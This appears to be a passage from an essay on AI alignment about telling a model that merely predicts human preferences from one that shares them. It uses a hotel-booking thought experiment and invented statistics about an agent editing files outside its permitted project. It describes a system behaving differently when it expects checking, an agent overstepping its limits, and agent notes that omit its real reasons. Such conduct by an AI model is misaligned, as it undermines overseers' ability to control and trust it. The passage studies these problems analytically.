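Classifying the sentences in such a document shows only what the developers were trying to install. A model could understand all of it and still act on something else, just as a dishonest accountant may know the tax code better than an honest one.

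### Telling misunderstanding from misdirection

One participant in the debate over Barnett's essay asked what it means to say that a language model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Someone who makes this claim should be able to say what they would expect to see if it were false.

Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, thought language models already cared about people's preferences and about their own guardrails. For him the question was whether powerful systems would care robustly. They would have to avoid acquiring other aims alongside the intended one, generalise it correctly, and keep to it on long tasks under much more pressure to succeed. He said he would change his mind if users couldn't talk models out of their rules, even without separate filters on inputs and outputs.

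A simple test is to change what people want and see whether the system's choice changes to match. If we raise Priya's predicted enjoyment of the chain hotel from 5 to 10 and leave the commissions the same, a system that serves her enjoyment will switch from the inn to the chain hotel, while the commission-seeker will keep booking the casino. The test only works if the system doesn't expect anyone to check, since otherwise the commission-seeker has a reason to switch too.

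The same distinction affects what developers should fix when an AI agent does something it had no permission to do. For example, an agent might be allowed to edit only one project's files. Its developers run it 200 times, and after each run they ask a fresh copy, with the same instructions, which files it is allowed to edit.

| | Stayed within the project | Edited other files |
|---|---|---|
| Copy stated the limit correctly | 180 | 9 |
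| Copy got the limit wrong | 8 | 3 |

Understanding evidently matters in these invented figures. The agent overstepped in 27% of the runs where its copy misstated the limit (3 of 11) and in about 5% of the runs where its copy stated it correctly (9 of 189). But clearer instructions could do little about those nine runs, which make up three quarters of the violations.

The agent may still have cared about the limit in those nine runs. A correct answer in a short quiz doesn't show that the limit played any part in the agent's reasoning six hours into a task. The agent may have lost track of the limit, decided that an exception applied, or given more weight to finishing the job. Any notes it wrote would help to separate these explanations, though they might leave out the real reason for its behavior. Developers would want reminders for an agent that forgets the limit, and a different kind of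 training for one that remembers it and carries on anyway.

The test depends on people being able to recognise a violation. In the discussion of Barnett's essay, one side pointed out that developers already train systems to do limited jobs without dramatic side effects, and treat this as ordinary engineering. The other side expected this to stop working once systems produce plans too complicated for people to supervise. One reply was that deep learning techniques can usually be tried on small models first and tend to carry over smoothly to larger ones. If so, developers should get some warning. But no small model can produce a plan that its developers are unable to judge, so tests on small models can't cover the case that worries the pessimists.
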